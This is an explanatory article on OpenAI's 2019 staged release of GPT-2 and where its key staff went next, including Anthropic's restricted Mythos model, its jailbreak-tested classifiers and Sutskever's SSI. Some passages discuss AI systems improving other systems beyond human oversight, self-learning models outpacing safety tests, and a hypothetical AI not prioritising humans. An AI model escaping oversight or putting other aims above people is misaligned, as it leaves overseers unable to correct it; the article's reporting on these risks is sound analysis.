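# Where the people behind OpenAI's GPT-2 release decision went next

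## The 2019 GPT-2 decision and the people behind it

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that writes by predicting the next word of a text. OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019 and published only a small version. It withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive writing. Over the next nine months OpenAI published larger versions, and on 5 November it released the full model.

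Dario Amodei, Jack Clark, Ilya Sutskever, Alec Radford, Miles Brundage and Irene Solaiman all worked on GPT-2 or its release, and all six have since left OpenAI. They went on to work in rival laboratories, independent research and AI policy. Most of them have continued to debate whether and how to release powerful models, the question they faced in 2019.

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. An open release puts the weights online for anyone to download. In a staged release, the developer publishes smaller versions first and leaves time between releases to study misuse. OpenAI later adopted iterative deployment, in which it puts successive models into use and learns about their risks from that use. GPT-2's staged release ended in an open release, but iterative deployment doesn't have to, because a company can offer a model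 through its own website without releasing the weights.

A staged release works only while the larger versions stay secret. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a paper by Solaiman, gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its developer began with hosted access, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

### What OpenAI built and what it feared

The full GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. OpenAI trained it on about 8 million web pages, collected by following links on the discussion site Reddit that had earned at least three points from users. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of the model on eight language datasets it had not been trained on. GPT-2 beat the best earlier result on seven. It could also translate, summarise and answer questions to some extent,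 though specialised systems were still much better at these tasks.

GPT-2's writing attracted more notice than its benchmark scores. Given an opening, the model could continue coherently for a page or more. OpenAI acknowledged that even on subjects well covered in the training data, such as Brexit, only about half the attempts were reasonable, and that the model sometimes described fires burning under water.

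OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misleading news articles, impersonation, fake social media posts, spam and phishing as dangers, all of them things people might do with GPT-2 rather than things it might do on its own. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers and others in the field, Shevlane found the phrase "malicious use of AI" as early as 2016, in an online answer by the AI researcher Ian Goodfellow. A 2018 report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, made the idea more concrete. Brundage was its first author, and OpenAI staff were among the others. The report considered whether researchers should sometimes delay publishing, but left the question open.

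Dario Amodei put the worry more simply in *The Next Word*, a *New Yorker* article (Seabrook, 2019). He said that a piece of writing had been "like a certificate" that a human was involved, and that this was no longer true after GPT-2.

OpenAI released the smallest of its four models and withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the other three. This was unusual because AI researchers normally put their code and models online with their papers. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, wrote that it was not sure the decision was right, and conceded that other groups could reproduce the work. It hoped to gain time for a discussion about publishing.

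### Nine months of releases

The February model had 124 million parameters, about 8% of the full size. (Older accounts give 117 million. OpenAI later corrected its counts, so the sizes it first gave as 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million are the same models as 124, 355, 774 and 1,558 million.)

OpenAI first described the plan as a staged release in May, when it published the 355-million-parameter version. It reasoned that many groups could already train a model as good, and that this version's risk of misuse was well below the full model's. It also began sharing the two larger versions privately with outside researchers studying the dangers.

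OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version in August and reported some research findings with it. Researchers at Cornell University had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person had first picked out the better samples, as a propagandist would. Automatic detectors were right only 90-odd per cent of the time, and OpenAI thought a working system would need at least 99.9%. Both findings were reasons for caution. But by then OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion parameters.

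ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) reported the final release on 5 November. OpenAI went ahead partly because readers had found the full model only slightly more credible than the August version, scoring it 6.91 out of 10 compared with 6.72. It had also seen "no strong evidence of misuse" and wanted to give other developers a complete example of a staged release. However, a terrorism research centre in its partner programme had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including jihadism and white supremacy. OpenAI also admitted that it could not know of every threat, and its reasons for release did not establish that the model was safe.

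### Publicity stunt or experiment

Many researchers thought the decision was marketing. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that machine-learning researchers complained of hype and of damage to academic openness, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt. Some critics also had practical objections. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had recreated the model, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding it slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because such models were the best tools for spotting their own output.

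OpenAI defended the decision by arguing that somebody had to try out new publication norms before the stakes rose. Clark, Brundage and their colleague Amanda Askell gave the interview in 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope* on the day of the announcement. Brundage pointed out that laboratories had held back results before, but that giving misuse as the reason, and doing so in public to start a debate, was new. Clark compared OpenAI to a lawn mower maker that opens its press campaign by announcing that the mower leaks a little oil.

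OpenAI followed this up in early March by co-hosting a dinner with the Partnership on AI, which brings companies and other groups together on AI policy. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley write in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research* that the guests played the review panel of an imaginary company and debated whether to publish. The appeal to norms had at least one visible effect. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced a replica of GPT-2 and promised to release it in defiance of OpenAI, but kept it private after talking to the laboratory and others.

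Shevlane's interviews suggest that OpenAI did want attention, as its critics said, but probably not for the reason they assumed. A senior member of OpenAI, identified by the pseudonym Cameron, said that the laboratory withheld the model partly as "a symbolic thing". Cameron argued that progress was fast and that the field would not be ready when it mattered unless it started changing its habits while the change still looked like a joke. People inside OpenAI had an obvious interest in giving this account, though admitting to symbolism is not very flattering. Shevlane also explains that the charge of hype was hard to dispel because calling a model newly dangerous implies that it is new, which researchers who compete for credit heard as a boast.

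People were still arguing about the GPT-2 decision in 2025, although by 2024 anyone could train an equivalent model from scratch for about $20, according to Willison (2024) in *GPT-2 five years later*. Clark (2024) published "a cold eyed reckoning" with the episode in *Import AI 375*, and Fortune (2025) covered a dispute over how OpenAI now describes it.

### Who decided

No document from 2019 names the person who made the final decision. Cameron gives the best account of how it came about, and describes a gradual shift in opinion more than a single ruling. Staff played with the model through 2018 and showed each other what it wrote. Some people urged OpenAI not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron was in an airport generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and posting samples that alarmed colleagues. Then, at the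 end of January, researchers at Google published a post about a related system and mentioned long, realistic articles as an exciting use. OpenAI's staff concluded that others were about to raise the subject, and wanted to frame it first.

The author lists add some firmer evidence about who was involved:

- **The technical paper (February)** has six authors: Radford, Jeff Wu, Rewon Child, David Luan, Dario Amodei and Sutskever. Nobody from the policy team is among them.
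- **The announcement (February)** has seven: Radford, Wu, Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Clark, Brundage and Sutskever. Here the builders and the policy staff signed together.
- **The follow-up report (August)**, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), lists its authors in descending order of contribution. Solaiman comes first, then Brundage and Clark. Radford and Wu are further down, and neither Dario Amodei nor Sutskever appears.

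Authorship shows who worked on something, but not who made the final decision. The author lists connect Dario Amodei and Sutskever to the original decision but not to the later study of its effects. Solaiman is listed on that study, which justified the later stages of the release, but not on the February announcement. Radford is the only one of the six on all three lists.

Three of the six had technical roles. Radford led the technical work with Wu. Sutskever, a co-founder, was chief scientist, and Dario Amodei was director of research. The other three worked on policy. Clark, a former technology journalist, was policy director. Brundage had joined in 2018 as a research scientist and worked on policy questions, and Solaiman was a researcher on the same team.

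| Person | Role in 2019 | Left OpenAI | Went on to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alec Radford | Researcher | December 2024 | Independent research |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder, chief scientist | May 2024 | Co-found Safe Superintelligence, an AI laboratory |
| Dario Amodei | Director of research | December 2020 | Co-found Anthropic, an AI developer |
| Jack Clark | Policy director | Around the end of 2020 | Co-found Anthropic |
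| Miles Brundage | Research scientist, policy | October 2024 | Independent policy research |
| Irene Solaiman | Policy researcher | By 2022 | Policy work, later at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models |

### The others, and who stayed

Six departures can give a false impression if they are the only careers in view, and other people had a hand in GPT-2 too.

- **Daniela Amodei** signed the announcement and later co-founded Anthropic with her brother and Clark.
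- **Amanda Askell** worked on the policy side, co-wrote the May update and the August report, and also moved to Anthropic.
- **Jeff Wu** shared the lead on the technical paper with Radford and, like him, put his name to all three documents.
- **Gretchen Krueger** was a co-author of the August report and resigned from OpenAI in May 2024.
- **David Luan** was an author of the paper and of the May update, and later co-founded the AI company Adept.
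- **Rewon Child** was an author of the paper, and the announcement thanks him and Luan for their work on the model.

Greg Brockman is the clearest case of a leader who stayed at OpenAI. He was a co-founder and its chief technology officer in 2019, and the announcement thanks him for comments on a draft. He was its president and the public face of its newest model when Thompson (2026) interviewed him in September 2026 for *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

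Sam Altman, whom most people now associate with OpenAI's decisions, became its chief executive in March 2019, a month after the GPT-2 announcement. In February he was co-chair of OpenAI's board and president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds startups. His name does not appear in the announcement's author list or acknowledgments.

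## Dario Amodei and Jack Clark at Anthropic

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with Daniela Amodei and other former colleagues. Dario Amodei is chief executive of the company, which makes the Claude models and competes directly with OpenAI. Clark became Head of Public Benefit in March 2026 and leads the Anthropic Institute, which Anthropic created to tell the public what it learns from building some of the most capable AI models. The institute combines three research teams. One tests the limits of what new models can do, and the other two study how people use AI and how it affects jobs and the economy.

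### Why they left

Amodei has explained his departure several times, each with a different emphasis. Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reported that he wanted to build a more trusted model. On an Indian investor's podcast, he talked more about technical strategy. NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Dario Amodei Explains Why He Left Sam Altman's OpenAI* reported that he believed strongly that models would improve as developers made them larger, and that his vision for AI differed from OpenAI's. He was blunter by June 2026, when Business Today quoted him asking why anyone would argue with a person when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them".

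An investigation by Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal* gives a more personal account. The text carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima traces the tension to 2016 and a group house in San Francisco where the Amodeis lived. eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry* summarises the story as a disagreement about principles that had become very personal by the time Amodei left.

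These accounts can all be true. Hagey interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders, so many of the sources had a side in the quarrel. Amodei has a side too, and he gave all of these explanations while running a competitor to OpenAI.

### Building what they warn about

Anthropic's founders warn that AI could do enormous harm, but they build some of the most powerful AI. They argue that powerful AI is coming whether or not they take part, so a cautious company that stays out only leaves the field to less cautious ones. In their view, a cautious company developing leading models can study them first-hand, show that safety measures are practical, and give governments inside knowledge. Amodei added in a 2026 interview that if the trustworthy companies agree on standards, the others will have little choice but to follow.

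The weak point is the word "whether", because Anthropic's own models give its rivals a reason to hurry, so the company may be helping to bring about the future it calls unavoidable. In July 2026 *AISN #77*, a newsletter from the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, described OpenAI as "racing intensely with Anthropic" and noted that both companies were publicising how much their models helped to build the next ones. Two months later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, quit the industry and accused them of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

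Nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic. Its rivals are close behind, which might mean that progress would have been only slightly slower without it, or equally that years of competition with it have made them faster.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, offered an answer to the charge that the company was racing. It required stronger safety measures for more capable models, and committed Anthropic to pause if its models became too capable for the measures it had ready. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause regardless of whether its competitors did.

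There is a reasonable case for that change. Fortune (2026) reported that experts think no single company can credibly slow down alone, because it would lose ground to less careful rivals. On this view, only a government-backed system could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. But the change weakens the original argument for Anthropic, because a leading company restrains the field less if it will stop only when everyone else does.

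On 18 November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. People who disagree that much about AI probably signed for different reasons.

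### Amodei's essays and proposals

In his best-known optimistic essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei wrote that powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 and could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He was still worried, and at an Axios conference in September 2025 he put the chance of things going really badly at 25%, a personal judgement rather than a calculation.

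Amodei wrote at length about the dangers of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) quoted him describing its arrival as "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". He doubted that political and social institutions were mature enough to handle it. He also criticised AI "doomerism", which he thought had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and had often relied on exaggerated language. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) found the remedies more worth reading than the warnings.

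Amodei told CBS's *60 Minutes*, in an interview broadcast in November 2025, that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few AI leaders, himself included, deciding the technology's future (Rogelberg, *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*, 2026).

In June 2026 he proposed giving some of that power to the government. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compared frontier models to airplanes, which have to pass safety tests before they carry passengers. The Indian broadcaster Public TV quoted the main proposals. Models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would need third-party testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and AI that automates research and development. The government could then block or reverse a release.

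In 2019, by contrast, OpenAI decided for itself what to do with GPT-2. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using frightening scenarios as marketing, a charge OpenAI also faced over GPT-2. It also expected them to say that Anthropic wanted strict rules to protect its own lead, though rules can favour a big company and still be good.

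Amodei went further on 12 September 2026, days after Coxon's resignation, when he called for a global slowdown of AI development in a 3,800-word essay, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). He wanted to give safety measures time to catch up. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Urges AI Industry To Slow Down* (2026) listed independent safety evaluations, common standards and global coordination among the proposals, and reported support from Sam Altman and Elon Musk.

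Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, and Anthropic has kept releasing stronger models since. That is consistent with his view that companies have to slow down together. It also means that Anthropic has not yet visibly given anything up as a result of his call.

His latest dispute is about how much people should let AI decide. On 25 November Axios reported that some people at Anthropic thought sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions from humans, and that leaders of rival companies objected. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) described a debate over whether people should willingly yield to AI.

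Amodei replied the same day, less than a week after the company's stock market debut, where BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to 'surrender' to AI* (2026) pictured him. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a post that Castro quoted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He opposed letting AI govern, but thought it clearly desirable in many cases to let it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a whole piece of software.

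Some software tasks involve building the next AI, a problem Amodei seemed to recognise. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), he said it might make sense to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks on the subject.

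### Clark's second thoughts about GPT-2

Clark has examined the GPT-2 decision more critically than most of its defenders. In a 2024 essay in his newsletter, *Import AI*, he explained that OpenAI's researchers had noticed that models became more capable as they grew, so they saw GPT-2 as the first of a series and worried about the later models.

Clark concluded that OpenAI had predicted the misuses correctly but had the timing wrong. Every misuse it listed in 2019 occurred, but mostly years later, with much better models, and with less serious effects than it had feared. OpenAI also missed what Clark considered probably the most disruptive use, which required no malice: people filling the internet with low-grade text to make money.

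Clark traced some of the errors to OpenAI's habit of imagining that misusers would be like its own staff. It had asked what "an evil OpenAI" would do with the model, although very few groups had comparable skills and money. Misuse spread when companies built tools that anyone could use, such as ChatGPT. Clark also admitted that OpenAI had run too few experiments to back up its claims. It had compared synthetic news articles with real ones, which helped, but it had run no experiment to support its warning about impersonation.

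Holding back the model may have backfired. Clark suspected that the decision provoked researchers into making copies to prove OpenAI wrong, and that there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had published everything. He was guessing at their motives, and some groups would have built large language models anyway, because the technique was promising and OpenAI had described it in a paper.

Clark's argument from cost is stronger. He started from a public estimate that GPT-2 cost $50,000 to train in 2019, and he put the 2024 cost at $250. He doubled both figures to be cautious, which gives a 200-fold fall in five years, from $100,000 to $500. Even a perfectly enforced restriction on models like GPT-2 would soon have had to cover almost anyone with a little money and some skill.

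Clark concluded from this that it was better to support a few policies that would be useful in any future than to bet on one detailed forecast. He was especially wary of giving governments new powers because he thought they seldom give powers back. He said he increasingly disagreed with proposals to license AI development, halt it worldwide, or make large open models harder to release. He still supported one recommendation from 2019, that governments should monitor what AI can do and how it affects society.

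Two years later, Amodei was asking for the government to have the power to block releases, which looks a lot like the licensing that Clark distrusted. But Clark had written that if AI kept improving as the industry expected, "it may be necessary to take significant regulatory actions", and that he worried nobody had properly assessed the downsides.

In the same issue, Clark answered a sceptical essay by Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech, who argued that people would notice a dangerous system and correct it. Clark wrote that AI systems might one day create and improve other systems at machine speed, which could make human oversight impossible, and that nothing about the technology ruled this out.

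Clark returned to these subjects in 2025. In *Import AI 410* he discussed people who go into AI policy because they literally believe AI could end the world, and said policy made on that basis is very difficult. In *Import AI 421* he covered a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on the technical tools governments would need to slow or stop AI progress. The institute's leaders think superhuman AI would kill everyone.

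Clark's *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (October 2025) was more personal. He compared people facing AI to a child scared of shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only a pile of clothes, but Clark thought that people who looked closely at AI would find real creatures. He was afraid because he was optimistic that the technology would keep improving. He wrote that AI was already improving parts of the next AI, though it was not yet improving itself.

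By 2026 this was one of the questions for Clark's institute, which asks whom to tell if AI begins to improve itself and how to govern such systems. In June an Anthropic co-founder wrote that "it would be good for the world to have the option" of slowing or pausing frontier development. Semafor presented this as a call for a slowdown, though having the option to pause is different from pausing. Anthropic said at the time that Claude was writing 80% of the company's code.

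### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-2

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. This was the closest Amodei and Clark's company had come to repeating the GPT-2 decision, and the model was far more capable than GPT-2.

| | GPT-2 (2019) | Claude Mythos Preview (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Feared harm | Fake news, impersonation, spam, phishing | Cyberattacks on important software |
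| Main evidence at the announcement | Samples of the model's writing | Thousands of previously unknown software flaws |
| Who got access first | Everyone, to a small version only | About 50 organisations, to the model itself |
| Time until general release | Almost nine months | Nine weeks, with safeguards added |
| Reason given for general release | No strong evidence of misuse | New safeguards against misuse |
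| Weights | Public since November 2019 | Not public |

The evidence of danger was much stronger in 2026. In 2019 Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed research at Nvidia, said there was no evidence that GPT-2 could do what OpenAI feared, according to Wikipedia's article *GPT-2*. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic cited specific flaws that Mythos Preview had found. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model had also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to take complete control of a machine.

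The software's maintainers had already fixed those flaws, so outsiders could look at the repairs. For many others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would let people check later that it had not altered its findings. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, thought the restriction sounded necessary. Although the findings established that the model could discover and exploit serious flaws, nobody could tell from them how many criminals would have used it or how much damage they would have done.

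OpenAI had shared its larger GPT-2 models privately with researchers who studied the risks, whereas Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that could reduce them, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The organisations were to use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. In May, the company reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

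This gave the delay a clearer purpose than OpenAI's had. A company that repairs a flaw is safer from every later model, whoever builds it. OpenAI had no comparable way to fix people's tendency to believe fake news. But the partners could find flaws faster than anyone could check and fix them, so the head start helped less than you would expect from the number of flaws they found.

It was also short. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 before Anthropic released any model of this class to the public. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* cited the UK's AI Security Institute in describing the model as similar to Mythos, if slightly worse, at carrying out a cyberattack. OpenAI offered a version to everyone and relied on safeguards to prevent dangerous uses. In 2019, too, other groups had built comparable models before OpenAI finished releasing GPT-2.

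Anthropic released its own model to the public on 9 June as Claude Fable 5. It said Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for risky requests and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When they flag a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker Claude model answers instead. Anthropic expected some harmless questions to trigger the classifiers, but said more than 95% of sessions would not be affected. It gave its existing partners Mythos 5, which had some of these limits removed.

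Anthropic paid outsiders to attack the safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets around the protections, but the UK institute made progress towards one in a brief test. A week before the launch, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built strong enough safeguards. The launch announcement did not mention that statement. It said Anthropic had been improving the safeguards for months, so the last tests may have persuaded the company that they were strong enough.

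On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend both models because of national security concerns about their hacking abilities. It had never intervened with GPT-2. On 10 June, Amodei had published the proposal for a government power to block releases. The government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the model worldwide the next day, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

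Part of the original restriction remains. The current models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, still share weights, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted security teams and life scientists can use the less restricted version. OpenAI ended its experiment by letting anyone download GPT-2. Anthropic's arrangement depends on keeping the weights secret, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the classifiers.

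## Ilya Sutskever and Alec Radford after OpenAI

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later. Unlike Anthropic, which limits access to its strongest models but still sells them, SSI has shown the public nothing. Alec Radford left OpenAI in December 2024 to do independent research. He has since co-written a paper on removing dangerous knowledge from models and helped build a model that anyone can download.

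### Sutskever's last year at OpenAI

In March 2023 Sutskever told The Verge that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research openly in its early years. OpenAI had just launched GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size or training data. He expected AI to become so powerful that open-sourcing it would soon look obviously unwise. He admitted that, for the moment, competition was a stronger reason than safety for secrecy.

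In July 2023, OpenAI put Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike in charge of a new Superalignment team. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. The team gave itself four years to work out how people could align superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then.

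On 17 November 2023 Sutskever and three other directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever signed it too, on 20 November, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Altman was back within a week, and Sutskever lost his seat on the board.

Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) attributed the quarrel to ideology, saying that Sutskever wanted to restrain the models and Altman wanted a profit-making company. Sutskever's testimony was mostly about Altman's conduct. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he described a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors, accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of his evidence came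 from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and he had not checked some of it with the people concerned. The two explanations overlap, since anyone who distrusts a chief executive will also worry about how that person handles a dangerous technology. But the testimony doesn't support the popular story that the board was trying to stop a particular model.

Sutskever also testified that, during the crisis, the board discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI, but he opposed it.

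When Sutskever left in May 2024, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. Jan Leike resigned at the same time and complained publicly that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI then broke up the Superalignment team, less than a year after announcing it.

### A company with no products

Sutskever founded SSI with Daniel Gross, an investor who had worked on AI at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. They said its first and only product would be a safe superintelligence. GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* quoted Sutskever saying that by "safe" he meant "safe like nuclear safety", rather than the "trust and safety" work of internet companies, which mostly deals with harmful content.

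The founders chose to have no other products mainly to avoid commercial pressure. SSI planned to do its research without the distraction of revenue targets and product launches (SiliconANGLE, 2026). *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s new AI startup* (Nolan, 2025) quotes SSI's website as saying it would also work on safety and capabilities "in tandem".

A staged release begins with the weakest model, as OpenAI's did in 2019, whereas SSI proposed to start with one stronger than any in existence. If SSI had made a mistake about safety, the public would first encounter it in the system where it could do the most harm.

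Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, and another $2 billion in April 2025 at $32 billion, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). The April investors included Alphabet and Nvidia, according to a source cited in Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*.

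Meta then tried to buy SSI. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he had refused but that Gross "in some sense said yes" (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). Gross, then chief executive, left for Meta in mid-2025, and Sutskever said nobody else from SSI followed. Sutskever became chief executive and Levy became president.

In July 2026 Nvidia invested a further $5 billion in SSI, by FutureSearch's count, and gave it priority access to its next-generation Vera Rubin hardware. The companies said this would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said in Nvidia's announcement. The three rounds add up to $8 billion, or about $160 million for each of SSI's roughly 50 employees.

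In August, Gavin Baker, whose fund has invested in SSI, said the company was about to launch its first model. Globes reported the claim, along with unnamed experts' speculation that the model could update its own weights while reading a document. A University of Toronto researcher had also posted about trying an impressive model from an unnamed company.

As of 14 November, SSI had released no model, product or paper and given no public demonstration, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026), and there has been no sign of any since. FutureSearch had cut its estimate of the chance that SSI would show anything in 2026 from 38% in August to 8%.

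### What Sutskever changed his mind about

In the November 2025 interview, Patel asked Sutskever whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence. Sutskever answered "maybe" and gave two reasons the plan might change. The practical reason was that superintelligence might take a long time. He guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person, and then become superhuman, was 5 to 20 years away. The other reason was that the world benefits from seeing powerful AI. He said an essay about what AI will do can be interesting, but watching an AI do it is incomparable.

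This second reason reflected a change in his thinking. "I now place more importance on AI being deployed incrementally and in advance," he told Patel. He had come to believe that hardly anyone can imagine AI much more powerful than today's, not even most of the people who build it, so somebody has to show it to them. He added that this might affect SSI's plans.

Sutskever still saw a good case for staying out of the market, where competition forces companies into difficult trade-offs. He also said that even a company going straight to superintelligence would release it gradually, and that the plans differ only in what the company releases first.

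In 2024 SSI had ruled out any release before safe superintelligence. By late 2025 Sutskever considered an earlier release possible and could argue for it, though he didn't promise one. A company can let people use a model without telling them how it works, and Sutskever showed no sign of going back on what he had said in 2023 about sharing research. When Patel asked how machines might learn as efficiently as people do, Sutskever said he had opinions but that circumstances made them hard to discuss.

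Sutskever's new position is close to OpenAI's iterative deployment. Patel made the usual argument for this approach, that planes and Linux became safer mainly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. He saw no reason why superhuman AI should be different. One possible reason is that a failure of superintelligence, unlike a plane crash, might leave no engineers alive to study it.

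### Learning on the job

Sutskever thinks of superintelligence as a system that can learn any job, rather than one that already knows them all. He compared it to a brilliant, eager 15-year-old sent off to become a programmer or a doctor. The system would keep learning after its release, partly by trial and error, as a new employee does. AI researchers call this continual learning.

Release decisions are harder for a system that keeps learning after release. GPT-2's weights did not change between February and November 2019, so OpenAI could study them for nine months and know that its findings would apply to the model people downloaded. A safety test of the system Sutskever compares to a 15-year-old would not cover that system after it had learned to be a doctor. Developers would have to keep testing it for as long as people used it, and be able to withdraw it if the results got worse.

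Patel also pointed out that copies of one model could learn thousands of different jobs at once and combine what they learned, which people can't do. The model might then become superintelligent in effect without ever redesigning itself. Sutskever thought very rapid economic growth was possible, and said its speed was hard to predict because much of the world moves slowly. His answer was about the economy and doesn't settle whether anyone could keep control of the model.

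Sutskever said companies should build AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life", meaning all beings that can feel. He believes this may be easier than making AI care about people alone, because he thinks the AI will itself be sentient. People seem to understand others using the same brain circuits they use to understand themselves, which may be why many of them feel for animals, and an AI might come to care about other beings in a similar way.

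Both steps are uncertain, since nobody knows whether AI will be sentient, and human empathy for animals hasn't prevented factory farming. Patel objected that if AIs are sentient, they could eventually number in the trillions, and an AI that cared equally about every sentient being would have little reason to put humans first. Sutskever conceded that his criterion might not be the best one, but he wanted it on a short list of ideas that companies could use when the time came.

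Sutskever said "the whole problem is the power," and he wanted some limit on the power of the strongest systems, though he didn't know how to impose one. He thought a powerful enough AI that single-mindedly pursued even a sensible goal might produce results that people disliked.

Sutskever connects this to SSI's research through generalization, a model's ability to apply what it has learned to new situations. He told Patel that models generalize much worse than people do. If a model learns human values from examples but misapplies them in new situations, alignment fails for the same reason that a coding model fixes one bug and introduces another. Better generalization could therefore make AI both more capable and easier to align. This would explain why SSI works on the two together, but it also means that a safety breakthrough at SSI could be a capability breakthrough, which the company would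 want to keep secret.

Sutskever also predicted that as AI comes to feel powerful, rival companies will work together on safety and become much more paranoid, and governments and the public will want to act. Altman's reported support for Dario Amodei's call to slow down in September 2026 fits the prediction that rivals will work together, although their companies kept competing.

### Safety work that outsiders cannot check

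SSI's secrecy leaves the public with little reason to believe that it is making AI safer. A company that publishes its methods lets other researchers look for mistakes. Even with GPT-2, OpenAI published enough for critics to argue that it had exaggerated the danger. Critics of SSI have only a founding statement, some interviews and a few announcements to go on.

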